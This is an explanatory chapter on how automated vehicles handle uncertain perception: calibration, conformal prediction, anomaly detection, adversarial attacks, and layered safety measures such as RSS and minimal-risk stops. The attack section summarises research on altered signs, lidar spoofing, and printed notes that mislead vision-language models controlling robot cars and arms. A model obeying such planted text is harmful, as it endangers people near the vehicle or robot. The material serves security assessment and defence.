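A system can be unsure what it has detected even when its sensors work well, so the planner needs calibrated confidence scores. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles in 2025 after an empty robotaxi hit a car in Las Vegas. The car had approached the robotaxi's lane from a driveway. The Verge Today's *Amazon zoox recall robotaxi las vegas crash software fix* attributes the risk to an "inaccurately confident prediction".

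To check calibration, a tester groups detections by confidence and counts how many are correct. The counts below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Actual accuracy | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% | 85% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 69% |
| 60% | 300 | 165 | 55% | 56% |

This detector is overconfident in every group. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average of the gaps, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 percentage points.

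The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score z by a constant T before converting it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. In this case T is about 1.7. A confidence of 95% corresponds to a raw score of 2.94. Dividing that score by 1.7 gives 1.73, or a confidence of 85%. The correction reduces the calibration error to about half a percentage point.

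Temperature scaling does not make the detector better at telling people from posters, because a woman who scored lower than a poster before the correction still does afterwards. It also corrects confidence only on average. Suppose 320 of the 400 detections in the first row were made by day, with 292 correct, and 80 at night, with 48 correct. The corrected confidence of 85% is then too low by day, when 91% of detections are correct, and much too high at night, when 60% are.

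Calibration also covers only the boxes that the detector reports. A perfectly calibrated detector can still miss half the pedestrians, because a missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no confidence score to check.

### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting values or on different samples of the training data. If five networks each estimate the probability that a shape at dusk is a pedestrian, the disagreement among their estimates provides information that a single score does not.

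| Scene | Five estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.60 |

In scene A, the networks give similar, uncertain predictions because the evidence is mixed, and a closer or clearer view would help. In scene B, the networks have learned different rules for such shapes, which suggests that the training data contained too few similar examples. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and more training data can reduce only the second.

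An ensemble of five networks needs roughly five times as much computing as one network. All five can still be wrong with high confidence, because networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between different kinds of sensor.

### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any network and does not require calibrated scores.

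Suppose a developer wants the set to be right 95% of the time, so the permitted error rate, α, is 0.05. The developer takes n = 999 labelled objects that the network has not trained on. For each, the developer computes an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. After sorting the scores from lowest to highest, the developer picks the score at position

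k = (n + 1)(1 − α) = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

(rounded up if it is not a whole number). If the 950th score is 0.88, the set for a new object includes every label with a probability of at least 0.12.

Now suppose the network gives the woman with the bicycle 45% for pedestrian, 38% for cyclist, 10% for vehicle and 7% for unknown. The set is {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the planner has to choose a path that is safe whether she is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

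The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

It holds if the 999 examples and the new object are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from the same conditions meet this requirement, but consecutive images of one pedestrian do not, for the same reason that their misses are not independent.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is narrower than it may seem:

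- It is an average over all objects. If 2.9% of people are children, the sets can be right for only half of the children and 96% of the adults and still reach 95% overall. A developer can calibrate each group separately, but a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 examples per group.
- It is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 999 examples, the true rate for one particular sample will usually lie between about 93.6% and 96.3%.
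- It does not limit the size of the set. A set that contains every label is always right and tells the planner nothing.
- In this form, it covers only objects that the detector has reported. A developer can also use the method to choose a detection threshold that limits the miss rate, but a strict limit may produce many ghosts.

The guarantee weakens when conditions change because the cut-off stays the same while the scores shift. In the example, 5% of correct labels have an error score above 0.88 in clear weather. If that share rises to 20% in fog, the sets contain the correct label only 80% of the time, but the system still presents them as 95% sets. If d is the most that any event's probability differs between calibration and driving conditions, the guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − d. At d = 0.2, a 95% guarantee becomes a 75% one. Nobody can calculate d for weather the developer has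 never recorded.

Adaptive versions of the method widen the sets after errors, which requires the car to detect those errors. It can check a predicted path a few seconds later by observing where the pedestrian went. Checking labels is much harder, because the car receives no correction during the drive if it labels a pedestrian as a cyclist.

### Recognising an unfamiliar object

The woman with the bicycle fits two labels that the network has learned, but a sofa in the lane fits none, so even a conformal set cannot include the right label for it. Methods for detecting such out-of-distribution inputs look for signs that the scene differs from the training data.

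The simplest method flags objects for which even the best label has a low probability. This often fails because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose the raw scores for pedestrian, vehicle and cyclist are 9, 4 and 3 for one object and 3, −2 and −3 for another. The gaps between the scores are the same, so both objects get a 99% probability of being a pedestrian, although the second provides much less evidence for any label. Energy-based methods keep the overall level by calculating

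E = −log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

This gives −9.01 for the first object and −3.01 for the second. The higher value marks the second as less familiar.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer* (2026) cites several other approaches. Nearest-neighbour methods compare the network's internal description of an object with stored descriptions of training examples, and flag the object if even the closest ones are very different. Likelihood methods estimate how probable the whole input is under a model of ordinary data. Outlier exposure trains the network on unusual objects so that it responds to them differently. This works best when the unusual objects it encounters in use resemble the ones the developer chose.

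Researchers usually compare these methods by their false-alarm rate at 95% detection. They lower the threshold until the method flags 95% of the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects, then measure the share of ordinary pixels it also flags. The first column shows results reported in *LARAD* (2026) for SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public test. The second shows results reported in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) for RoadAnomaly, an earlier set of 60 images.

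| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan (anomaly track) | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 40.8% | – |
| RbA (2023) | 11.6% | 4.9% |
| LARAD (2026) | 2.5% | – |
| UNO | 2.0% | – |
| Mask2Anomaly (2024) | – | 13.5% |
| cDNP (2023) | – | 9.8% |
| OodDINO | – | 2.1% |

The rate has fallen from 41% to about 2% since 2022, which is a large improvement. The two results for RbA also show how much the rate depends on the test images.

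A false-alarm rate of 2.5% would still cause problems on the road. If the road fills 300,000 pixels of an image, the method wrongly flags 7,500 of them, more than twice as many as an adult 39 metres away would cover in an image from the pedestrian study's camera. Software can discard scattered pixels, but a solid patch looks like an obstacle. Scoring by pixel also gives large objects more weight. If a cow covers 19,000 pixels and a brick covers 500, a method that finds the whole cow and misses the brick has detected 97% of the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects.

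*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that standard tests ignore everything outside the road and pavement, so they do not count false alarms on buildings, trees and sky. The paper therefore also evaluates its method on whole images. An assessor should do the same if the vehicle's software acts on alarms from anywhere in the image.

Real driving also contains far fewer surprises than these test sets. In the earlier long-tail example, a car met an unusual object about once every 1,000 miles. At 30 mph and ten images a second, that is one encounter in about 1.2 million images. A method that raised a false alarm in 1 image in 10,000 would produce about 120 false alarms for each real object. Raising an alarm only after detecting an object in several images would remove many of these false alarms.

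In the test sets, an alarm is correct if the object is outside a fixed list of classes, whether or not it is dangerous. The planner also needs information about whether the object is solid and in the car's path.

### How much time a warning has to give

A warning to a driver helps only if it leaves enough time to act. In simulator studies, drivers typically take two to three seconds to brake or steer after an urgent request to take over, and some take much longer, especially if they were doing something else. Drivers need longer to fully understand the traffic again than to take hold of the wheel. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers some Level 3 motorway systems, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself.

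The table shows how far ahead of an obstacle the warning has to come if the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road.

| Time the driver needs | At 45 mph | At 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 49 m | 101 m |
| 3 seconds | 89 m | 164 m |
| 10 seconds | 230 m | 383 m |

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a car at 70 mph cannot detect a stopped lorry early enough to warn a driver who needs three seconds to respond, so it has to warn the driver about the fog before a lorry comes into view. An alert immediately before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes, is almost useless to a driver who has not already noticed the danger.

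A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road already, and Tesla relies mainly on this rather than on alerts. But NHTSA's letter suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In the October crash, a car hit a parked patrol vehicle in California, and its driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on. If it was on and he was asleep, he would not have seen a yellow message shown without a chime.

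Drivers learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, so more frequent and louder alerts are not always better. A developer may have a good reason to soften an alert, but should be able to show that drivers still respond in time.

When there is no driver, the automated driving system has to respond to the warning. It can slow down as its detection range shrinks, avoid the area, or start a minimal-risk manoeuvre if it cannot continue safely. It does not spend seconds handing over control, but it still has to act before it enters the smoke or fog, because a driver behind may not see a car that has stopped inside.

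An assessor can test all of these checks together on recorded drives by finding every case in which the vehicle had no reliable track of a person or another vehicle by the time it had to brake. The assessor then counts how many of these failures followed a warning, or an automatic reduction in speed, that came early enough to prevent a collision. If 60 of 100 failures followed such a warning or slowdown, the other 40 were silent, and neither a driver nor a planner could have prepared for them. The assessor also has to count warnings per hour when perception was working normally, because a system that warns all the time would have no silent failures.

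## Testing against deliberate deception

The failures described so far happen by chance, but an attacker who wants an automated vehicle to miss a stop sign or brake unnecessarily can choose the place and moment and repeat whatever works. A developer can measure how often fog occurs, but the frequency of attacks depends on how easy they are and how many people want to carry them out. A trick that works on one car may also work on every car with the same software.

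### Why a small, chosen change can alter the output

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a network gets it wrong, often with a change too small for people to notice. A simplified detector shows how this can happen. It multiplies the brightness x of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and a stop sign scores 3, which means 95% confidence. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by one brightness step out of 255, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.1. If an attacker uses the weights to move each pixel one step in the direction that lowers the score, all 10,000 effects add up and the score falls by 10, to −7. Confidence drops to about 0.1%, although the sign looks the same to a person.

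Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in roughly this way. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* that such attacks exploit differences between the features that networks learn and those that people use. Networks trained on similar images often learn similar features, so a pattern designed for one network sometimes works on another.

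A printed pattern covers only part of the image, so it has to change those pixels much more than an attack that alters the whole image, and it has to keep working as the distance and light change. Other kinds of deception don't rely on a network's sensitivity to crafted patterns. A projected image of a pedestrian may look real to a person too, and laser light aimed at a lidar corrupts the measurement before any network processes it.

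### Four kinds of attack

Altered traffic signs are the best-studied kind of deliberate deception. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested them on production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. *GhostImage* (2020) describes an attack that projects patterns into a camera's image. In lidar spoofing, an attacker's laser creates false points or removes real ones. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues demonstrated this on a moving car in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed text to mislead a vision-language model that controlled a small robot car.

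| Study | Target | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Sign recognition in four production cars | Rooftop car park, 5 mph | 6.67% |
| *GhostImage* | Image classifiers, with three cameras | Indoors and outdoors | Up to 100% |
| Sato and colleagues | Lidar pedestrian detector on a car with a human driver | Private test road, 60 km/h | At least 96%, until the car was 20 m away |
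| Burbano and colleagues | GPT-4o giving commands to a robot car | Photos from the robot's camera, with printed signs | 88–93% |

The rates are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the car failed to display the sign when it mattered, while the other studies mostly counted individual images or scans.

### Why most altered signs failed on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Wang and colleagues tested whether such results apply more widely. They tried three published methods of hiding stop signs and 25 mph signs on 2023 and 2024 car models from four of the best-selling brands in the United States.

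Of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, both involving the same car, hid the stop sign from it in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods. With only three runs per combination, a pattern that works half the time would fail every run one time in eight. The tests were also limited to sunny afternoons.

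Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappeared, and cleared it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach. An attack with an independent 90% chance of working at each of ten points would hide the sign only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

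But memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars, because no attack worked on the one car without it, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. A more likely explanation for most of the failed attacks is that the patterns, designed for publicly available networks, did not transfer to the cars' own networks.

Memory also makes a false sign more effective, because one detection is enough. A pattern with a 10% chance of being detected as a sign at each of ten points would produce a remembered sign 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues tested patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that networks detect as traffic signs. The patterns succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across distances, angles and light conditions, and 97% of the time on the sign recognition systems of two production cars. Wang and colleagues' car tests covered only attacks that hide real signs,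 so the two results don't conflict. An assessor should test both kinds of attack, because a design that resists one may be more vulnerable to the other.

### When a wrong detection changes how the car drives

An attack that fools a detector may have no effect on the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) points to attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail but had no effect once tracking, planning and control were included. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that none of the representative earlier attacks it tested caused a collision or traffic violation in a closed-loop system. Attacks designed for the whole driving system were much more effective, so the failure of earlier attacks is only limited reassurance. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, false signs caused needless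 emergency stops in every run, while the older attacks tested for comparison caused none.

An attack can work better at some distances than at others. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes infrared displays placed in front of a speed limit sign. A 20-centimetre display worked well at every distance tested, but a 10-centimetre one worked well only from 10 metres or more away. With the smaller display, a car might therefore read the sign correctly only when it is close and has little time to respond.

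*PHANTOM* (2025) covers drawings that look like solid objects from a particular viewpoint. In simulated evening and night scenes, the deception succeeded 50–100% of the time at 4 to 7 metres. A car at 25 mph cannot stop within that distance, so it can only brake hard or swerve.

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked for it. In another test, Autopilot stopped the car in the road because a stop sign appeared in a billboard advertisement for an eighth of a second. Requiring the system to detect an object for longer before reacting would filter out such brief images, but it would also delay braking.

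The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should not have detected a projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues think the car braked as a precaution even though only the camera detected an obstacle. If so, the other sensors were correct, and the rule for combining the sensor readings caused the needless braking. These tests used Tesla hardware from 2020 or earlier, so current cars may respond differently.

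### Removing a pedestrian from lidar data

Sato and colleagues placed a pedestrian 2 metres to the side of the lane and drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards her at up to 60 km/h. Without an attack, the detector found her every time when the car was 10 to 40 metres away. During an attack, it missed her at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. If she had been in the lane and first detectable at 20 metres, a car travelling at 60 km/h would have hit her at about 38 km/h, assuming it braked at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay.

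Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting, varying the interval between two pulses and accepting only echoes with the same interval. Sato and colleagues developed an attack to get past this check and tested it on one such lidar. During the attack at 60 km/h, the detector missed a pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres it missed her 50% of the time, but it had missed her 51% of the time without an attack, so the attack had no measurable effect there. An assessor should compare an attack's success rate with the ordinary miss rate at the same distance.

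The researchers also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. In a normal run, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. During an attack, it hit the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In another test, a false wall made the vehicle stop and stay stopped. The false-wall attack works only on older lidars with a predictable scanning pattern.

All the detectors in these tests used only lidar, so the results do not show whether a robotaxi with cameras and radar would miss the pedestrian. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks to collisions, finds that removing an object from lidar data is dangerous when lidar dominates the fusion and the attack continues at close range. The older fusion detectors that found nothing without lidar points would be vulnerable. A car that brakes whenever its camera channel alone reports a pedestrian would be much less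 vulnerable, though it might also brake for a projected image of a pedestrian. Sato and colleagues consider current sensor fusion far from a sufficient defence and note that researchers have also attacked cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors.

### Text that misleads robots and vehicles

Burbano and colleagues placed a second vehicle in front of their robot car, so that the correct command was to stop. Without a misleading sign, GPT-4o wrongly output the command to proceed about 4% of the time. This error rate rose to 87.8% with a misleading sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with the sign standing to the side. For InternVL, a smaller model, the error rate was 17% without a sign, 54% with the sign on the vehicle, and 42% with it to the side.

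In one example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move. The model had perceived the obstacle, so a better detector would not have helped.

Printed notes could also mislead robot arms in workplaces. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that planned how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables, based on photographs of a real workspace. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but those that posed as official instructions worked 57–80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models are more than a year old, so an assessor needs to repeat the test on the model the robot uses.

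Masking all text in the photographs reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Telling the models to ignore written instructions reduced it to 6.7% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Gemini. Neither defence impaired the sorting task, but a robot that handles medicines may have to read labels, which masking would prevent.

A road vehicle can't ignore all text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that turned right because of an advertisement but drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. The model has to distinguish text that applies to it from text that doesn't, so a defence against misleading advertisements must still let it respond to road signs.

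### What defences cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training uses altered images to teach a network to give the right answer despite small changes chosen to fool it. In a 2017 MIT experiment with small photographs of ten kinds of object, this training raised accuracy under a strong attack from about 4% to 46%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95% to 87%. Later methods have done better on both measures. A similar loss of accuracy on unaltered images could still make a pedestrian detector more dangerous overall if attacks are rare.

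A certified bound is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the network's answer. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University certified correct answers for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Their network classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same type. The certified change, if spread evenly over an image, was only about a third of one brightness step per colour value, so the guarantee would not cover a sticker on a sign. Researchers have developed separate certificates for stickers and patches, but Burbano and colleagues leave using them against misleading text to future work.

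Consistency checks look for evidence that contradicts a detection:

- Nassi and colleagues combined four small networks that examine an object's light, context, surface and depth in the camera image. The check caught 99.4% of projected objects with no false alarms in its tests. In use, a false alarm could make a car disregard a real pedestrian.
- Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, compare the movement calculated from lidar with that measured by inertial sensors, which laser light does not affect. This detects spoofing and limits errors in the vehicle's own position, but it doesn't restore a missing pedestrian.

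Removal attacks leave an unusual, random pattern of points, which Sato and colleagues expect to be easy to detect. Recovering the scene is much harder, because the remaining data is nearly random noise, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026). A car that detects the attack can at least slow down, but this means anyone able to trigger the alarm can also slow the car.

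Hardware can reject false echoes before they reach the software. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar chip designed to fingerprint its signal by varying both the interval and the relative strength of two pulses. In an indoor test, this method preserved 73% of the points under attack, whereas none survived without it, and it lost no points when there was no attack. That may be enough to detect a pedestrian, since Sato and colleagues found that an attack had to remove about 95% of the points to fool their detector completely. But Nonaka's team applied the strength check afterwards to recorded data, and they did not test the newer attack designed to get past fingerprinting.

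*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that uses ordinary mirrors to hide objects from lidar or create false ones. Even a perfect fingerprint on the lidar's pulses would probably not stop it, because a mirror redirects those same pulses and the echoes carry the correct fingerprint. Comparing the lidar data with camera or radar data could reveal the discrepancy.

### Have such attacks injured anyone?

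None of the real crashes described earlier was attributed to deliberate deception, and the collisions in this research were staged or simulated. There is no well-known case of a road or workplace injury caused by such an attack. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because an attack can look like an ordinary perception failure. A projected image disappears when the projector is switched off, and a log of only the final list of detected objects would not show why a pedestrian was missing. An investigator trying to distinguish an attack from a fault needs the raw camera images and lidar data from the seconds before the crash.

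## Limiting the harm when perception is wrong

Some perception errors, whether accidental or deliberately caused, will get past every test and self-check. The rest of the vehicle then has to keep them from injuring someone. Several layers of protection can do this, but each has gaps.

| Layer | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks that persist | A changed label, a short gap in detection | A person the system never detected |
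| Braking for unidentified objects | A wrong or missing label | Hazards that are not solid, such as deep water |
| Speed matched to visible distance | Late detection in poor visibility | A person in plain view whom the detector misses |
| Separate emergency braking | A miss by the main system, a planner that fails to brake | A miss that both systems share |
| A checker that can overrule the planner | A dangerous path | An object missing from the checker's own data |
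| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | A failure that the system notices | A silent failure |
| Remote assistance | A scene that the car recognises as confusing | An emergency that lasts only seconds |

### Tracks that survive a new label or a parked van

In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the woman's movement history each time her label changed. A tracker can avoid this by storing the label separately from the movement. Suppose a person is 4 metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. The tracker may assign probabilities of 40% to cyclist, 35% to pedestrian and 25% to unknown, but at the recorded speed the person will reach the lane in about 2.9 seconds whichever label is correct.

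If a pedestrian walks behind a van, the tracker can keep estimating where she might be. After two seconds she could still be where she disappeared, or about 6 metres further on if she started to run, so the planner must treat that whole stretch as possibly occupied. Missed detections while the van hides her are not evidence that she has gone, so the tracker should drop her only after the sensors have had a clear view of everywhere she could be and found nothing.

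A vehicle should assume that a person near it is still there until it has evidence that they have moved away. This would have helped in San Francisco, where the Cruise robotaxi had no evidence that the woman it hit had done so. Similarly, a vehicle should keep obeying an officer's order to stop until it has evidence that the order has been lifted.

Persistent tracks also prolong false detections. If a false detection lasts two seconds longer, the car may brake for two seconds longer, so developers usually let confidence in an object fall once the sensors stop detecting it. As confidence falls, the car can slow gently instead of making an emergency stop.

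### Braking without knowing what the object is

A planner can be designed to brake for an object only if the object has been labeled, or to brake unless the label shows that the object is safe to ignore. The second rule is safer because a wrong or missing label is then more likely to cause an unnecessary stop than a collision. It would have kept Waymo's car from hitting the utility pole, unless the system had confidently labeled the pole as harmless.

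The rule works only if the sensors detect something solid. It does not cover a hole in the road, and it may miss floodwater, which can look like a flat surface.

### Why lower speed helps with almost any error

A lower speed leaves room to stop in fog or beside a parked van, and it also reduces the harm from errors that have nothing to do with visibility. The table assumes that a car on a dry road doesn't detect a pedestrian until they are 15 metres ahead, for whatever reason, and brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second.

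| Speed when the car detects her | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | Stops just short of her |
| 30 mph | 18 mph |
| 35 mph | 27 mph |
| 40 mph | 34 mph |

Starting 5 mph faster turns a near miss into an 18 mph collision. If the car never detects the person, it hits her at full speed, so driving slower reduces the impact speed in that case too.

Slowing down is also sensible when a vehicle's perception is uncertain. After its June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo changed its software to reduce speed when a car detects that it may be in one.

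### A separate emergency brake

An independent emergency-braking system has its own sensors and computer and intervenes only when a collision is imminent. It can brake for a pedestrian if the main system missed her, or detected her but planned badly. Darkness or dirt may still make both systems miss the same person.

Waiting until the last moment keeps false alarms rare but limits what the brake can achieve. If braking at a deceleration a begins T seconds before the car would hit a stationary person, the car can stop only from speeds up to

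v = 2aT

If a car is one second from hitting a person at its current speed and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop in time only from 14 metres per second (31 mph) or less. From 45 mph, it would still hit the person at about 25 mph. Developers also need a rule for when systems issue conflicting commands, and they usually have the car follow the command for harder braking.

### A simple checker for a complex planner

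Nobody can examine every decision a large neural network might make, so engineers can let the complex planner propose a path and have a much simpler program, the checker, compare it with a short list of rules. The checker might test whether the path stays clear of every detected object, whether the car could still stop if the vehicle in front braked hard, and whether the tyres have enough grip for the planned turn. If the path fails, the car follows a fallback path it has already prepared, usually a controlled stop.

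Engineers can test a checker's short list of rules far more thoroughly than a neural network. But if the checker uses the same object list as the planner, neither can account for a pedestrian missing from that list. In Tempe, a checker that relied on Uber's predictions would have approved the path until the woman was almost in front of the car. One that calculated her movement directly from lidar points could have rejected the path earlier.

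The fallback needs checking as well, as the Cruise crash showed.

### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye published in 2017, is the best-known set of rules for such a checker. Its longitudinal formula gives the smallest safe gap to a vehicle travelling ahead in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

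If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The terms are:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the distance.
- v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car promises to apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front vehicle.

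The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers in the worst case, where it is still accelerating when the front car brakes. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Suppose a robotaxi follows a lorry and both travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph). Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a 2 m/s², b_min 6 m/s² and b_max 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres

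If the robotaxi keeps at least this gap and brakes as specified when the gap becomes too small, it cannot run into the lorry, provided the lorry brakes no harder than assumed. This is proved mathematically, but the result depends on the chosen values. If a wet road limits the robotaxi's braking to 4 m/s² while the lorry can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap grows to 40 metres.

The proof also assumes that the robotaxi measures the gap and speeds correctly. Suppose its software reports a gap of 22 metres when the true gap is 19. The checker approves the gap. The lorry then brakes at 8 m/s², and the robotaxi responds exactly as RSS requires but still hits the lorry at 6 metres per second (13 mph).

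An equally ordinary error in speed is worse. If the gap really is 22 metres but the lorry is travelling at 17 metres per second instead of 20, the safe gap is 29 metres and the impact speed is about 20 mph. If the detector misses the lorry, the checker cannot calculate a gap.

A developer can add a margin for errors of known size. To allow for both of these errors, the robotaxi would have to stay 32 metres behind the lorry instead of 22. No margin covers a lorry that the robotaxi fails to detect, so RSS reduces the risk from bad planning much more than the risk from bad perception. The Mobileye researchers treated sensing errors as a separate problem.

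### Where to stop

The simplest minimal-risk manoeuvre is to brake in the lane, which requires little information about the surroundings but may leave the car in the path of traffic. Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but the system must detect what is beside, behind and under it. Driving on slowly to a safe place relies most heavily on perception, which may already be failing.

A cautious stop can obstruct other traffic, as two incidents in San Francisco show. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes how some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections with dead traffic lights during a power cut in December 2025, and other drivers had to steer around them. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that during a flood on 18 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of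 the few passable lanes. The car avoided the water, but stopping a little earlier or in another lane would have let traffic through.

An assessor should ask where the car will stop in each part of its operating domain, and what happens if that place is occupied or flooded.

### Help from a remote worker

In remote assistance, a person looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a route. The car usually still steers and brakes itself, because a delay in the connection would make remote driving risky. A remote worker can recognise things the software has trouble interpreting, such as a firefighter waving the car through.

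Remote help works only if the car asks for it and there is time to wait for it. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, which was too late to prevent the dragging. Help can also take much longer. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped at a flooded intersection in the November storm. Waymo's staff got the car into the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts.

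A storm or power cut makes many cars ask for help at once. If a city had 500 robotaxis and each needed three minutes of help every five hours, five remote workers would be busy on average. One passenger quoted by Barmann said that his car pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. If all 500 cars needed three minutes of help every nine minutes, about 167 workers would be busy. After the power cut, Waymo said that a surge in requests to confirm what to do at dead traffic lights had caused a backlog.

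The passenger in the storm also couldn't reach customer support and guessed that too many people were calling. A developer can reduce this dependence by putting no more cars on the road than its staff could help at the worst moment.

### The car that slowed down and drove into a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* gives the car's speed as roughly 40 mph, but the filing gives 40 mph as the speed limit.

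This was mainly a failure to act on what the system had perceived. Slowing down on weak evidence of a hazard is usually sensible because the car can then confirm or rule out the hazard from closer up while it still has room to stop. But driving closer to floodwater may not help much, because cameras and lidar detect its surface and not its depth. If the car can't establish that the water is shallow, it has to stop before reaching it. The US National Weather Service warns that 30 centimetres of rushing water can carry away most cars.

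The other layers might not have helped, because water is not a solid obstacle and the RSS distance formula covers vehicles, not floods. A car with a detailed map could estimate the water's depth by comparing the height of the waterline with that of the mapped road, but this would not reveal whether the water had washed the road away.

Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles and concerned only "higher speed roadways". Traffic behind the vehicle may have made the software less likely to stop there, but the filing leaves the cause blank.

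### Narrowing where and when the fleet drives

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Narrowing the operating domain is faster than changing the software. The restriction reached every affected car that day, while new software would have needed development and testing. Narrowing the domain also doesn't depend on the car's own perception, because the operator can use a forecast to keep a car off the road before there is any water to detect.

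But it protects only against floods that somebody expects. A month later, a Waymo car in Atlanta stalled in water that almost reached its headlights. AccuWeather reports that on a separate ride on 20 May, a car drove through flooded streets several times before leaving a journalist stranded. Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta and in five cities in Texas and Tennessee.

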